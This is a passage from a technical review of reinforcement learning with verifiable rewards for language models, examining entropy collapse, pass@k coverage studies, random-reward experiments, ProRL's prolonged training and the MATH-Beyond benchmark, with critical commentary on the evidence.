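The researchers suspect that Qwen3's developers had already optimised it heavily for AIME-style problems, whereas AppWorld requires new strategies. Before training, Qwen3 completed fewer than 10% of the normal AppWorld tasks. But the researchers attribute this to its long reasoning passages, so part of the later gain may come from learning to write shorter reasoning.

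The researchers also trained the 8-billion-parameter model in two stages, on maths and then on AppWorld, or in the opposite order. Models trained with GRPO in the first stage did much worse in the second than those trained with DAPO or REPO-R, which the researchers attribute to lost entropy. However, if each model kept the same algorithm throughout, part of the gap may have arisen in the second stage, since GRPO also did worse than the other two when the model was trained only on AppWorld. Using one algorithm for all three models in the second stage would separate the effect of the earlier training from that of the second-stage algorithm.

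The researchers concede that strictly on-policy training still loses entropy when the base model already favours correct answers. For example, Qwen2.5-32B completed almost 40% of the normal AppWorld tasks before training. Its entropy collapsed when it was trained with RLOO, and it scored three points lower than with LOOP on both sets of tasks.

However, entropy did not collapse quickly when Qwen2.5-32B was trained with LOOP and GRPO. The theory doesn't explain this, since their repeated updates should have made the loss of entropy worse. The researchers conclude that the base model strongly affects entropy whatever the algorithm.

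### Controllers that act on individual tokens

Three other controllers from 2026 intervene on individual tokens. Xu and colleagues call theirs on-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO). *STARE*, by Luo, Sun and colleagues, changes the weight of rare tokens. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, by Jang, Lee and Kim, proposes a selective KL penalty called FRACT. All three groups report results on maths or reasoning tests, but they use different training data and baselines, so only the gains within each row are comparable.

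| Controller | What it adjusts | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPEFO | Weights of all tokens, by their estimated effect on entropy | 52.4 against 50.1 (7B), 51.9 against 50.1 (4B) |
| STARE | Weight of the rarest 10% of tokens in rewarded answers | 54.4 against 49.1 (7B), 52.0 against 46.1 (14B), 60.7 against 56.1 (32B) |
| FRACT | KL penalty on a small set of tokens | 3.4 to 4.5 points above KL-Cov (1.5B to 7B) |

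STARE multiplies the advantage of its chosen tokens by 1.1 whenever the average entropy of a batch is below 0.3. Above that level, training is ordinary GRPO. Such a small change can be enough because much larger effects on entropy nearly cancel, leaving only a small net loss, as Cui and colleagues measured. When Luo and colleagues removed the entropy threshold, even a factor of 1.01 slowed the collapse, while 1.05 made entropy grow steadily and 2 made training diverge.

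*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* gives another reason why a few tokens matter so much. About half of all tokens in generated reasoning have an entropy below 0.01, so their entropy can hardly fall further.

In a 5,000-step run of the 7-billion-parameter model, entropy under GRPO fell to near zero within 1,000 steps, and accuracy stopped improving at about the same time. With STARE, accuracy kept rising until the end. The benefit of STARE therefore depends partly on training for a long time.

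OPEFO estimates how much each token raises or lowers entropy, then rescales the increases and decreases so that they balance. If the increases in a batch add up to 40 and the decreases to 60, it multiplies the increases by 1.2 and the decreases by 0.8, so both come to 48. Xu and colleagues call the usual imbalance severe, but the average adjustment during training was only 0.001, so decreases exceeded increases by about 0.2%. A small imbalance can still cause a collapse if it persists.

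Most of OPEFO's lead over ordinary GRPO comes from on-policy training. On the 7-billion-parameter model, taking one step per batch instead of eight raised average accuracy from 45.5% to 50.1%, although entropy still collapsed. Balancing the tokens added another 2.3 points. A fixed adjustment of 0.001 gave 49.8%, no better than on-policy GRPO. Xu and colleagues present the fixed adjustment as an improvement only because their comparison lists ordinary GRPO's score as the on-policy score. They also chose checkpoints by average score on the test benchmarks.

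Their pass@64 results on AIME 2024 show that entropy can be a poor measure of useful variety. Training with a plain entropy bonus scored 54.9%, and its entropy grew out of control late in the run. On-policy GRPO scored 66.5% with entropy near zero, and OPEFO scored 68.4%.

Jang and colleagues tested FRACT against a control that most entropy methods lack. They applied the same total KL penalty at random, and the model with 1.5 billion parameters gained only 0.9 points. When they reversed FRACT's selection rule, the model did 0.7 points worse than with GRPO. Where the penalty is applied therefore seems to matter more than its total size. On the 7-billion-parameter model, FRACT raised both pass@1 and pass@64 on all four benchmarks.

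## The Tsinghua study: base models given many attempts

Policy entropy doesn't show which problems a model can solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, counted the problems that models solved before and after RLVR, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models generally caught up and then solved more problems. This is the main evidence that RLVR only sharpens a model.

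For maths, the researchers tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They added two models with strong AIME scores, DAPO-32B and Oat-Zero-7B, which comes from the Dr. GRPO paper. They also tested two models trained on code and one trained on geometry problems with diagrams. These three had already had other post-training, so their "base model" is the model just before RLVR.

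Both versions of a model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens in most tests. The researchers used a sampling temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which at each position keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

### Why the curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems. Training raises the success rate on one from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers it on the other from 0.02 to 0. With independent attempts, pass@k on a problem with success rate $p$ is $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives these averages:

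| Attempts $k$ | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven attempts. More sampling can't help the trained model, because it always fails the second problem.

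Lowering the success rate on the second problem would not increase the expected reward. But with a success rate of 0.02, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer 85% of the time, so the problem rarely contributes a gradient. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same weights. Within a single problem, more likely correct answers also gain probability relative to rarer ones.

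Pass@k can't distinguish an impossible answer from a very rare one. If the trained model's success rate on the second problem had fallen to 0.001 instead of 0, its average pass@256 over the two problems would be 0.61 and would keep rising with more attempts.

### Coverage on real problems

With 128 attempts per question, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of Minerva's science and maths questions than its RLVR-trained version did. On AIME 2024, the trained model initially led by nearly 30 points, but the base model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The same pattern appeared in the code and geometry tests.

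The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and the trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In one stretch of LiveCodeBench, the model solved 23 problems before training and 20 afterwards, losing four and gaining one.

Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each one on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, then tested the resulting models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. One of the six, ReMax, uses the reward of the model's most likely answer as its baseline.

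| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| REINFORCE++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

The algorithms' pass@1 scores differ little compared with how far they all fall below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues call this shortfall the sampling efficiency gap. On the Omni-MATH test, it ranges from 41.0 to 45.3 points by the scores above, though their text gives a narrower range of 42.6 to 43.9. The base model can solve 69% of the problems within 256 attempts, so a policy that made those solutions reliable would score 69% on the first attempt, but none of the trained models reached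 30%.

In the table, RLVR doesn't always reduce coverage. With 256 attempts, three of the six trained models beat the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six did on MATH500, though the differences are small and MATH500 leaves little room for improvement.

Clear losses appeared when GRPO training continued:

| GRPO training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@256 |
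| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

With 128 prompts per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. By then, pass@1 was 14 points higher on the training problems than on the test problems, so the model had overfitted. Some of the lost coverage may come from repeating a small set of problems rather than from reinforcement learning itself. A larger and more varied training set would help separate the two causes.

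A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. At the theoretical optimum, the penalty preserves the proportions among correct answers, so this result shows that a real training run can be far from that optimum. Using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@128 slightly, but the base model still scored higher when given enough attempts.

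### Could the base model have written the trained model's answers?

Solving the same problems doesn't mean using the same solutions. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

The researchers sampled 16 answers from each model to each of two AIME problems and measured the answers' perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to an answer's tokens. An answer whose tokens each had probability 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's own answers. The researchers conclude that the base model's distribution already contains the trained model's reasoning paths.

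Two problems are very few for such a general conclusion, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains one crucial token that the base model would choose once in a million times. That token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, because its log-probability of −13.8 is divided by 1,000. The answer's perplexity would look ordinary, although the base model would almost never write that answer. The lists of solved problems are better evidence because they record correct answers that the base model actually produced.

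Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate answers written by a stronger model, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts tested. Oat-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model, did not. Distillation gives a model solutions it might never have sampled itself. But DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model that had been through reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't show where DeepSeek-R1's own abilities came from.

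Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current RLVR methods. They point out that reinforcement learning discovered new strategies in Go and Atari games. A language model has far more possible actions, so training has to start from a pretrained model to find any correct answers. Pretraining also limits the search, because answers very unlike those the pretrained model would produce are usually nonsense and receive no reward. The researchers suggest better exploration and training with several turns of feedback from an environment, and they leave open whether larger-scale training could take a model beyond what its base model can do.

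### Lucky guesses

With 1,024 attempts, a model might reach the right number through faulty reasoning. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include it 64% of the time. The base model could therefore score higher on pass@k because its guesses vary more, rather than because it can solve the problem.

To test this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved, those with a success rate above 0 but below 5%. On GSM8K, each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, the researchers removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. Among these, the base model solved seven hard problems, of which five had a valid solution, one did not, and one was ambiguous. The trained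 model solved six, four of them with a valid solution.

These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole effect, but the AIME sample is small and judging validity is hard. For example, the paper presents as correct a base model solution that contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The solution requires adding 195, 367, 562 and 900, which gives 2,024, but the model writes 1,924. It then subtracts 805 instead of $437 + 2 \times 234 = 905$. The two errors of 100 cancel, giving the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but a strict grader would reject the solution.

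To score reasoning systematically, Wen and colleagues (2025) later proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. This can greatly change the comparison. If a model reaches the right answer in 2% of attempts but reasons correctly in only a tenth of those, its pass@256 is 99% and its CoT-Pass@256 is 40%. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, cite Wen and colleagues for the view that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. The metric still requires a reliable judge of reasoning, which is difficult to get, as the example with the two cancelling errors shows.

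Code is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the base model's advantage on code.

### Sampling settings

The settings used for sampling can also remove correct answers. Suppose a model chooses between two approaches with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.6, these become 0.975 and 0.025. The first approach alone exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.95, so the model never takes the second, however many attempts it gets. RLVR makes distributions more peaked, so these settings may remove more alternatives from the trained model than from the base model.

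Yue and colleagues addressed this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. On AMC 2023, a temperature of 0.9 raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to about 0.47. In the example above, the model would still sample both approaches at that temperature. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. A higher temperature spreads probability over all tokens, including useless ones, and doesn't necessarily restore a solution that training has made rare.

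### Random rewards

If RLVR mainly brings out existing abilities, even a reward unrelated to correctness might help. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a random reward of 1 or 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the required box by 13.8.

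Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python code. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote code and then wrote the program's output itself, since it couldn't run the code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

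In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards favour a good habit because of clipping. Without clipping, the policy gradient would average to zero, because each token is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage. A token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the upper limit, but it loses its gradient once it falls below 0.72. Clipping therefore limits this token's random decreases but not its increases, so it favours tokens that were already likely. In runs without clipping, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, depending on the random seed.

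*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's pretraining data probably included test problems from widely used benchmarks. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results also fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

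Neither explanation is conclusive. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes a third, which is that stronger models benefit more. Its supporters argue that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal, and they report gains on models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with random tokens and found that the results of random-reward training differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem. This suggests that the prompt itself can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

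Whatever the mechanism, a random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so the model must already have had the ability behind the gain. Correct rewards may do more than bring out existing ability. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code first rose and then fell as its accuracy without code improved. Llama and OLMo models rarely gained from random rewards, so the result provides little evidence about models without a similar habit to amplify.

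### Problems that training appears to solve

Du and colleagues looked for new abilities by identifying 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed before RLVR and solved afterwards. They then let the base model try each problem 64 times.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the 29 solved by the base model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

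So the base model could already solve every one of them. However, "failed" here means a wrong answer under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. On average, the base model's sampled answers to these problems were right almost a quarter of the time. The result shows that gains on a single attempt can be misleading, but the base model solved these problems too often for them to test the limits of what RLVR can teach.

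Some of the apparent gain came from better formatting. In a shorter run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to be in the required format, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when any correct final answer counted. Du and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into interpretable features, to find the features that training had strengthened. Most concerned layout, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical delimiters. Strengthening them in the base model without reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 19.2% when answers had to be in the required format.

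Prompting can also produce part of the accuracy gain that RLVR does. On GSM8K, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the same as the 76.0% it reached after RLVR without examples. On MATH-500, a harder test, the examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RLVR raised it to 61.4%.

Du and colleagues found that their early plateau came from a learning rate that had decayed towards zero. When they continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they call a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. Because this gain was measured on one attempt, it could come from making existing solutions more reliable, and it doesn't show that the model found solutions beyond the base model's reach.

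### Training for coverage

Coverage might fall simply because the usual objective doesn't reward it. One remedy is to train on pass@k itself. For a problem with success rate $p$, the objective becomes $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

With $k = 8$, a gain in success rate has a weight of 6.9 at $p = 0.02$, 0.66 at $p = 0.3$ and almost zero at $p = 0.9$. In the two-problem example, training would favour raising the success rate on the rarely solved problem over making the other one more reliable, whereas the ordinary objective weights gains on both equally.

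This approach has two limits. If the policy almost never solves a problem, there is usually no correct sample to apply the larger weight to. The objective also depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, so it doesn't distinguish a policy that solves a problem in one way from a policy that solves it in ten.

Rewarding unlikely correct answers addresses the second limit. Suppose the reward for a correct answer is divided by the answer's current probability, with no gradient through the divisor. The factor cancels against how often the policy samples the answer, and the expected gradient is

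$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Every correct answer now gets the same push, however rare it is. In the earlier example of two correct answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 and a wrong one with 0.2, the logits change in proportion to −0.2, +0.6 and −0.4. The rarer correct answer catches up with the more common one, and training converges when each has probability 0.5.

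Dividing the reward by an answer's probability adds noise, because a correct answer with probability 0.001 would get a reward of 1,000. Complete answers from a language model are far less likely than that, so a practical method has to group similar answers or limit the reward. REPO-R is milder and gives rare tokens in correct answers a slightly larger advantage. Sinha, Elango and Liu proposed inverse probability scaling in 2026 to prevent collapse onto one outcome. But if a maths problem has only one correct final answer, scaling by that answer's probability can't preserve the different ways of reaching it.

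Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) describe another approach, vector policy optimization, in *Beyond the Best Guess*. It scores answers on several criteria and trains the model to produce a set of candidates that make different trade-offs. They report that it improves pass@k but lowers pass@1.

Their own method, evolution strategies, doesn't use the probabilities of tokens at all. At each step, a program makes $N$ copies of the model, adds a different random perturbation $\epsilon_n$ to the weights of each, and measures how well the copies do. It then moves the weights towards the perturbations that did better than average:

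$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat r_n\,\epsilon_n,$$

where $\hat r_n$ is the normalised reward of copy $n$ and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that 30 copies were enough to fine-tune a language model.

The method maximises the average reward of all the perturbed copies, so it favours weights that still work after small random changes. Hayes and colleagues argue that this inherently preserves variety. The argument isn't conclusive, because for very small perturbations the update follows the gradient of ordinary expected reward, which doesn't preserve variety. Any advantage must come from the size of the perturbations or the path that training takes.

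The measured advantage of evolution strategies is large, though. On GSM8K, in six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, evolution strategies usually overtook reinforcement learning at two attempts. On harder maths tests, Hayes and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion parameters and found no number of attempts at which the base model beat its trained version. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they also counted the problems each method gained and lost relative to the base model, using Oat-Zero to represent reinforcement learning.

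| Benchmark | Evolution: gained | Evolution: lost | Reinforcement learning: gained | Reinforcement learning: lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

After reinforcement learning, the model failed to solve 106 problems across the three tests that the base model had solved, and on more than a quarter of them it gave the same wrong final answer almost every time. But it also solved 52 that the base model had not, which is more than one would expect if trained models could solve only what their base models can. Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance, because a problem that a model solves in 1 of 100 attempts on average has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. Sampling the base model a second time and counting the problems it appears to gain and lose would show how large this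 effect is.

Oat-Zero also comes from another team with its own training recipe, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the algorithm. The GSM8K comparison is more direct because Hayes and colleagues trained both sets of models. They work at Cognizant, which develops the method. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), a Cognizant post about the research, acknowledges that evolution strategies did not perform best for every combination of model, benchmark and number of attempts. If other groups reproduce the results, that would show that a model can become more accurate on its first attempt without losing coverage.

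## ProRL: training for much longer

In May 2025, NVIDIA researchers published *ProRL: Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models*. They argued that earlier tests of reinforcement learning had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task, and that base models catch up with RL-trained models mainly in fields such as maths, where the base models were already well trained. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* contrasts the usual few hundred training steps in one field with more than 3,000 steps across five fields.

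All the ProRL runs started from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It has 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate answers written by DeepSeek-R1. The first version of ProRL trained for 2,000 steps and the second for 3,000. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, describe the training data for the first, about 136,000 problems in all:

| Type of task | Problems | Reward |
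| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 40,000 | pass or fail |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | graded |
| Science | 25,000 | pass or fail |
| Code | 24,000 | share of tests passed |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | graded |

The puzzles come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate and check about 100 kinds of problem. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

### Keeping a long run from collapsing

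The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1.2, which makes the answers more varied. At 0.6, both the reward and the accuracy on AIME 2024 fell early in training. But the higher temperature only delayed entropy collapse, so ProRL also used two techniques from DAPO. The first was unequal clipping limits, with a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper limit of 0.4, which let rare tokens gain probability faster. Reducing the lower limit to 0.1 gave higher entropy but worse results. The second was dynamic sampling, which drops prompts that the model always or never solves.

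ProRL also used a weak KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.0001$. Other developers had dropped the penalty, but mostly when training from base models. ProRL started from a model that could already write coherent long reasoning, and the penalty helped preserve that ability along with some entropy.

Over a long run, the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, and the penalty on this divergence grows and can come to dominate training. ProRL therefore replaces the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the policy, which brings the divergence back to about zero.

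The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what this does. If each stage of training reached its optimum before the next reset, the policy after $n$ stages would be

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,n\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

the same as after one stage with a penalty $n$ times weaker. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that is right 10% of the time would reach 45% in the first stage, 86% in the second and 98% in the third. The proportions among correct answers would still be those of the original model. So in this idealised case resets let training continue, but they don't favour new solutions over familiar ones.

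When the researchers extended the first run, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After they reset the reference model, with the other settings unchanged, validation scores kept improving. That reset also cleared the optimiser's stored state, so the new reference model may not be the only reason for the improvement. Several later resets came with other changes, such as new data, a penalty for answers that never end, or 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16. The second version of ProRL reset the reference model every 200 to 500 steps without clearing the optimiser's state.

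### Better scores and the claim of novelty

*Scaling Up RL* reports single-attempt gains of about 15 points on maths, 14 on code and 55 on logic puzzles. The last figure overstates the gain in reasoning, because part of it comes from learning the answer format. The starting model tended to put its answer in a box, as in maths problems, but the puzzle checker expected answer tags, so the model did badly even on simple arithmetic. The researchers say the tag format is relatively easy to learn.

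The broader claim is that the model learned solutions the starting model didn't have. According to the blog post *rlvr entropy collapse* (2025), pass@1 and pass@16 both rose throughout training. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the question, because base models often catch up with trained models only after tens or hundreds.

To assess novelty, the researchers measured how many short word sequences (n-grams) the answers shared with pretraining text. The overlap fell, which NVIDIA takes as a sign of "true innovation rather than rote memorization". This is weak evidence, because an old method in new wording also has low overlap, and the measure doesn't show whether the starting model could have written the same answer.

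NVIDIA also says that ProRL achieved strong pass rates on tasks where base models always failed. That claim depends heavily on how many attempts the base model gets.

### The same model with thousands of attempts

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL with its starting model using up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL. To separate reasoning from formatting, the researchers clarified the instructions and accepted answers in other formats. The table shows the percentage of questions solved on eight of the puzzle tasks, with one attempt and with the largest number of attempts tested.

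| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest number | Base | ProRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 nodes | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| Number patterns (arc_1d) | 1 | 4 | 2,048 | 57 | 68 |
| Boxnet | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| Counting legs | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |
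| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 1,024 | 100 | 88 |
| Power functions | 47 | 62 | 1,024 | 100 | 90 |

Both models eventually solved every question in the first two tasks. The base model got no dice question right in four attempts, but solved them all when given 8,192. A score of zero on a few attempts is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do a task.

ProRL stayed ahead on the next three tasks, but the base model was still improving when the test ended. On boxnet, the base model needed 16,384 attempts to match ProRL's score with 512. On graph colouring with 20 nodes, the base model's score rose from 41% to 76% between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts. If attempts are independent, doubling them should raise a 41% score to at most 65% on average, so either the curve is noisy or something in the sampling changed, but in both cases the score hadn't levelled off.

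ProRL lost coverage on the last three tasks. On the leg-counting questions, it solved 30% after two attempts and additional attempts did not raise that share, while the base model rose from 4% to 40%.

A set of tests separate from these puzzles covered maths, science, code, logic and factual questions. On those tests, the first version of ProRL solved 36 questions that the base model missed but failed 163 that the base model solved. The second version gained 48 and lost 175. Luck probably accounts for some of these changes, but it would produce about as many gains as losses. Coverage also fell from 23% to 18% on short factual questions and from 46% to 43% on one set of coding problems, which suggests that the loss is not limited to maths.

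ProRL avoided entropy collapse. On five maths tests, Wu and colleagues found that its average token entropy was 0.52, compared with 0.44 for the base model, so its wording varied more. However, its final answers varied less, with their entropy over 32 attempts per question falling from 1.30 to 0.66.

ProRL's answers were also shorter, at about 6,500 tokens instead of 10,400. Most of its training allowed only about 8,000 tokens per answer, so some of the lost questions may need longer reasoning.

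### MATH-Beyond and the expansion rate

If a base model already solves nearly every problem on a test, a trained model has little room to show anything new. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built the *MATH-Beyond* benchmark to avoid this. They started with 53,682 competition problems from the DAPO and DeepScaleR collections and kept those with whole-number answers that are easy to check. They then removed every problem that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts, and sampled randomly from the rest. To rule out wrong answer keys, they kept a problem only if o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two much stronger models, reproduced the listed answer.

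Finally, they gave 21 open models 1,024 attempts at each problem. The benchmark has 181 problems that at least one model failed, including 41 that all 11 base models failed. GPT-5 rated the problems' difficulty at a median of 4 out of 10, so they aren't exceptionally hard for people.

The expansion rate is the share of the base model's unsolved problems that the trained model solves within 1,024 attempts. It leaves out problems that only the base model solved. The last column of the table gives these losses, which can be calculated from the paper's separate counts of the problems each model left unsolved.

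| Trained model | Method | Base model failed | Newly solved | Expansion rate | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 | 5.2% | 33 |
| ProRL, version 1 | reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 | 7.8% | 31 |
| ProRL, version 2 | reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 | 9.6% | 38 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 | 21.2% | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 112 | 66 | 58.9% | 21 |
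| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 116 | 77 | 66.4% | 13 |

Compared with the first version of ProRL, the longer-trained version solved two more of the problems that the starting model had missed, but failed seven more of those it had solved. Both versions solved fewer of the 181 problems overall than the starting model.

Even the small expansion rates may be too high, because the base model would probably solve a few of its failed problems if tested again. Luck is much less likely to explain the distilled models' 59% and 66%.

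Some of the benchmark problems may have been in ProRL's training data, since its maths problems also came from DeepScaleR. This overlap would normally make the test too easy, but it may have made little difference here. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer, and the rewards in the other groups provide no training signal.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning fails to find reasoning that these models could learn from a teacher. They acknowledge that the comparison with distillation is uneven. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B started from models that had only been pretrained, while ProRL's starting model had already made the easiest gains through distillation. For the same reason, ProRL can't show what long reinforcement learning does to a purely pretrained model.

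*The Invisible Leash* makes a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same maths dataset with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, and with DAPO. Over five tests with 256 attempts per problem, supervised fine-tuning gained 97 problems and lost 46, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110.

The Skywork result is the best sign that reinforcement learning can do more. Its developers used a higher temperature and adaptive entropy control, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues think allowed more exploration. But Skywork is also a larger model with a different starting point, so the cause isn't clear. ProRL's evidence comes from a single line of training on one small model. With 1.5 billion parameters, that model may have too little capacity to improve in five fields without losing something, and only comparable long runs on larger models could test this.

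### More rollouts after the plateau

ProRL itself eventually "hit a wall", according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued from the 3,000-step model with 512 rollouts per prompt instead of 16. Their argument concerns correct answers that the policy doesn't happen to sample. When training rewards the correct answers in a group, the probabilities still have to sum to one, so an unsampled correct answer can lose probability. In their analysis, which treats each answer as a single token, the size of this effect depends on

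$$\sum_i p_i^2\,(1-p_i)^N,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $N$ the number of rollouts. An answer with probability 0.01 is absent from 85% of groups of 16 but from only 0.6% of groups of 512.

The table shows average scores after further training. The last row comes from NVIDIA's later post.

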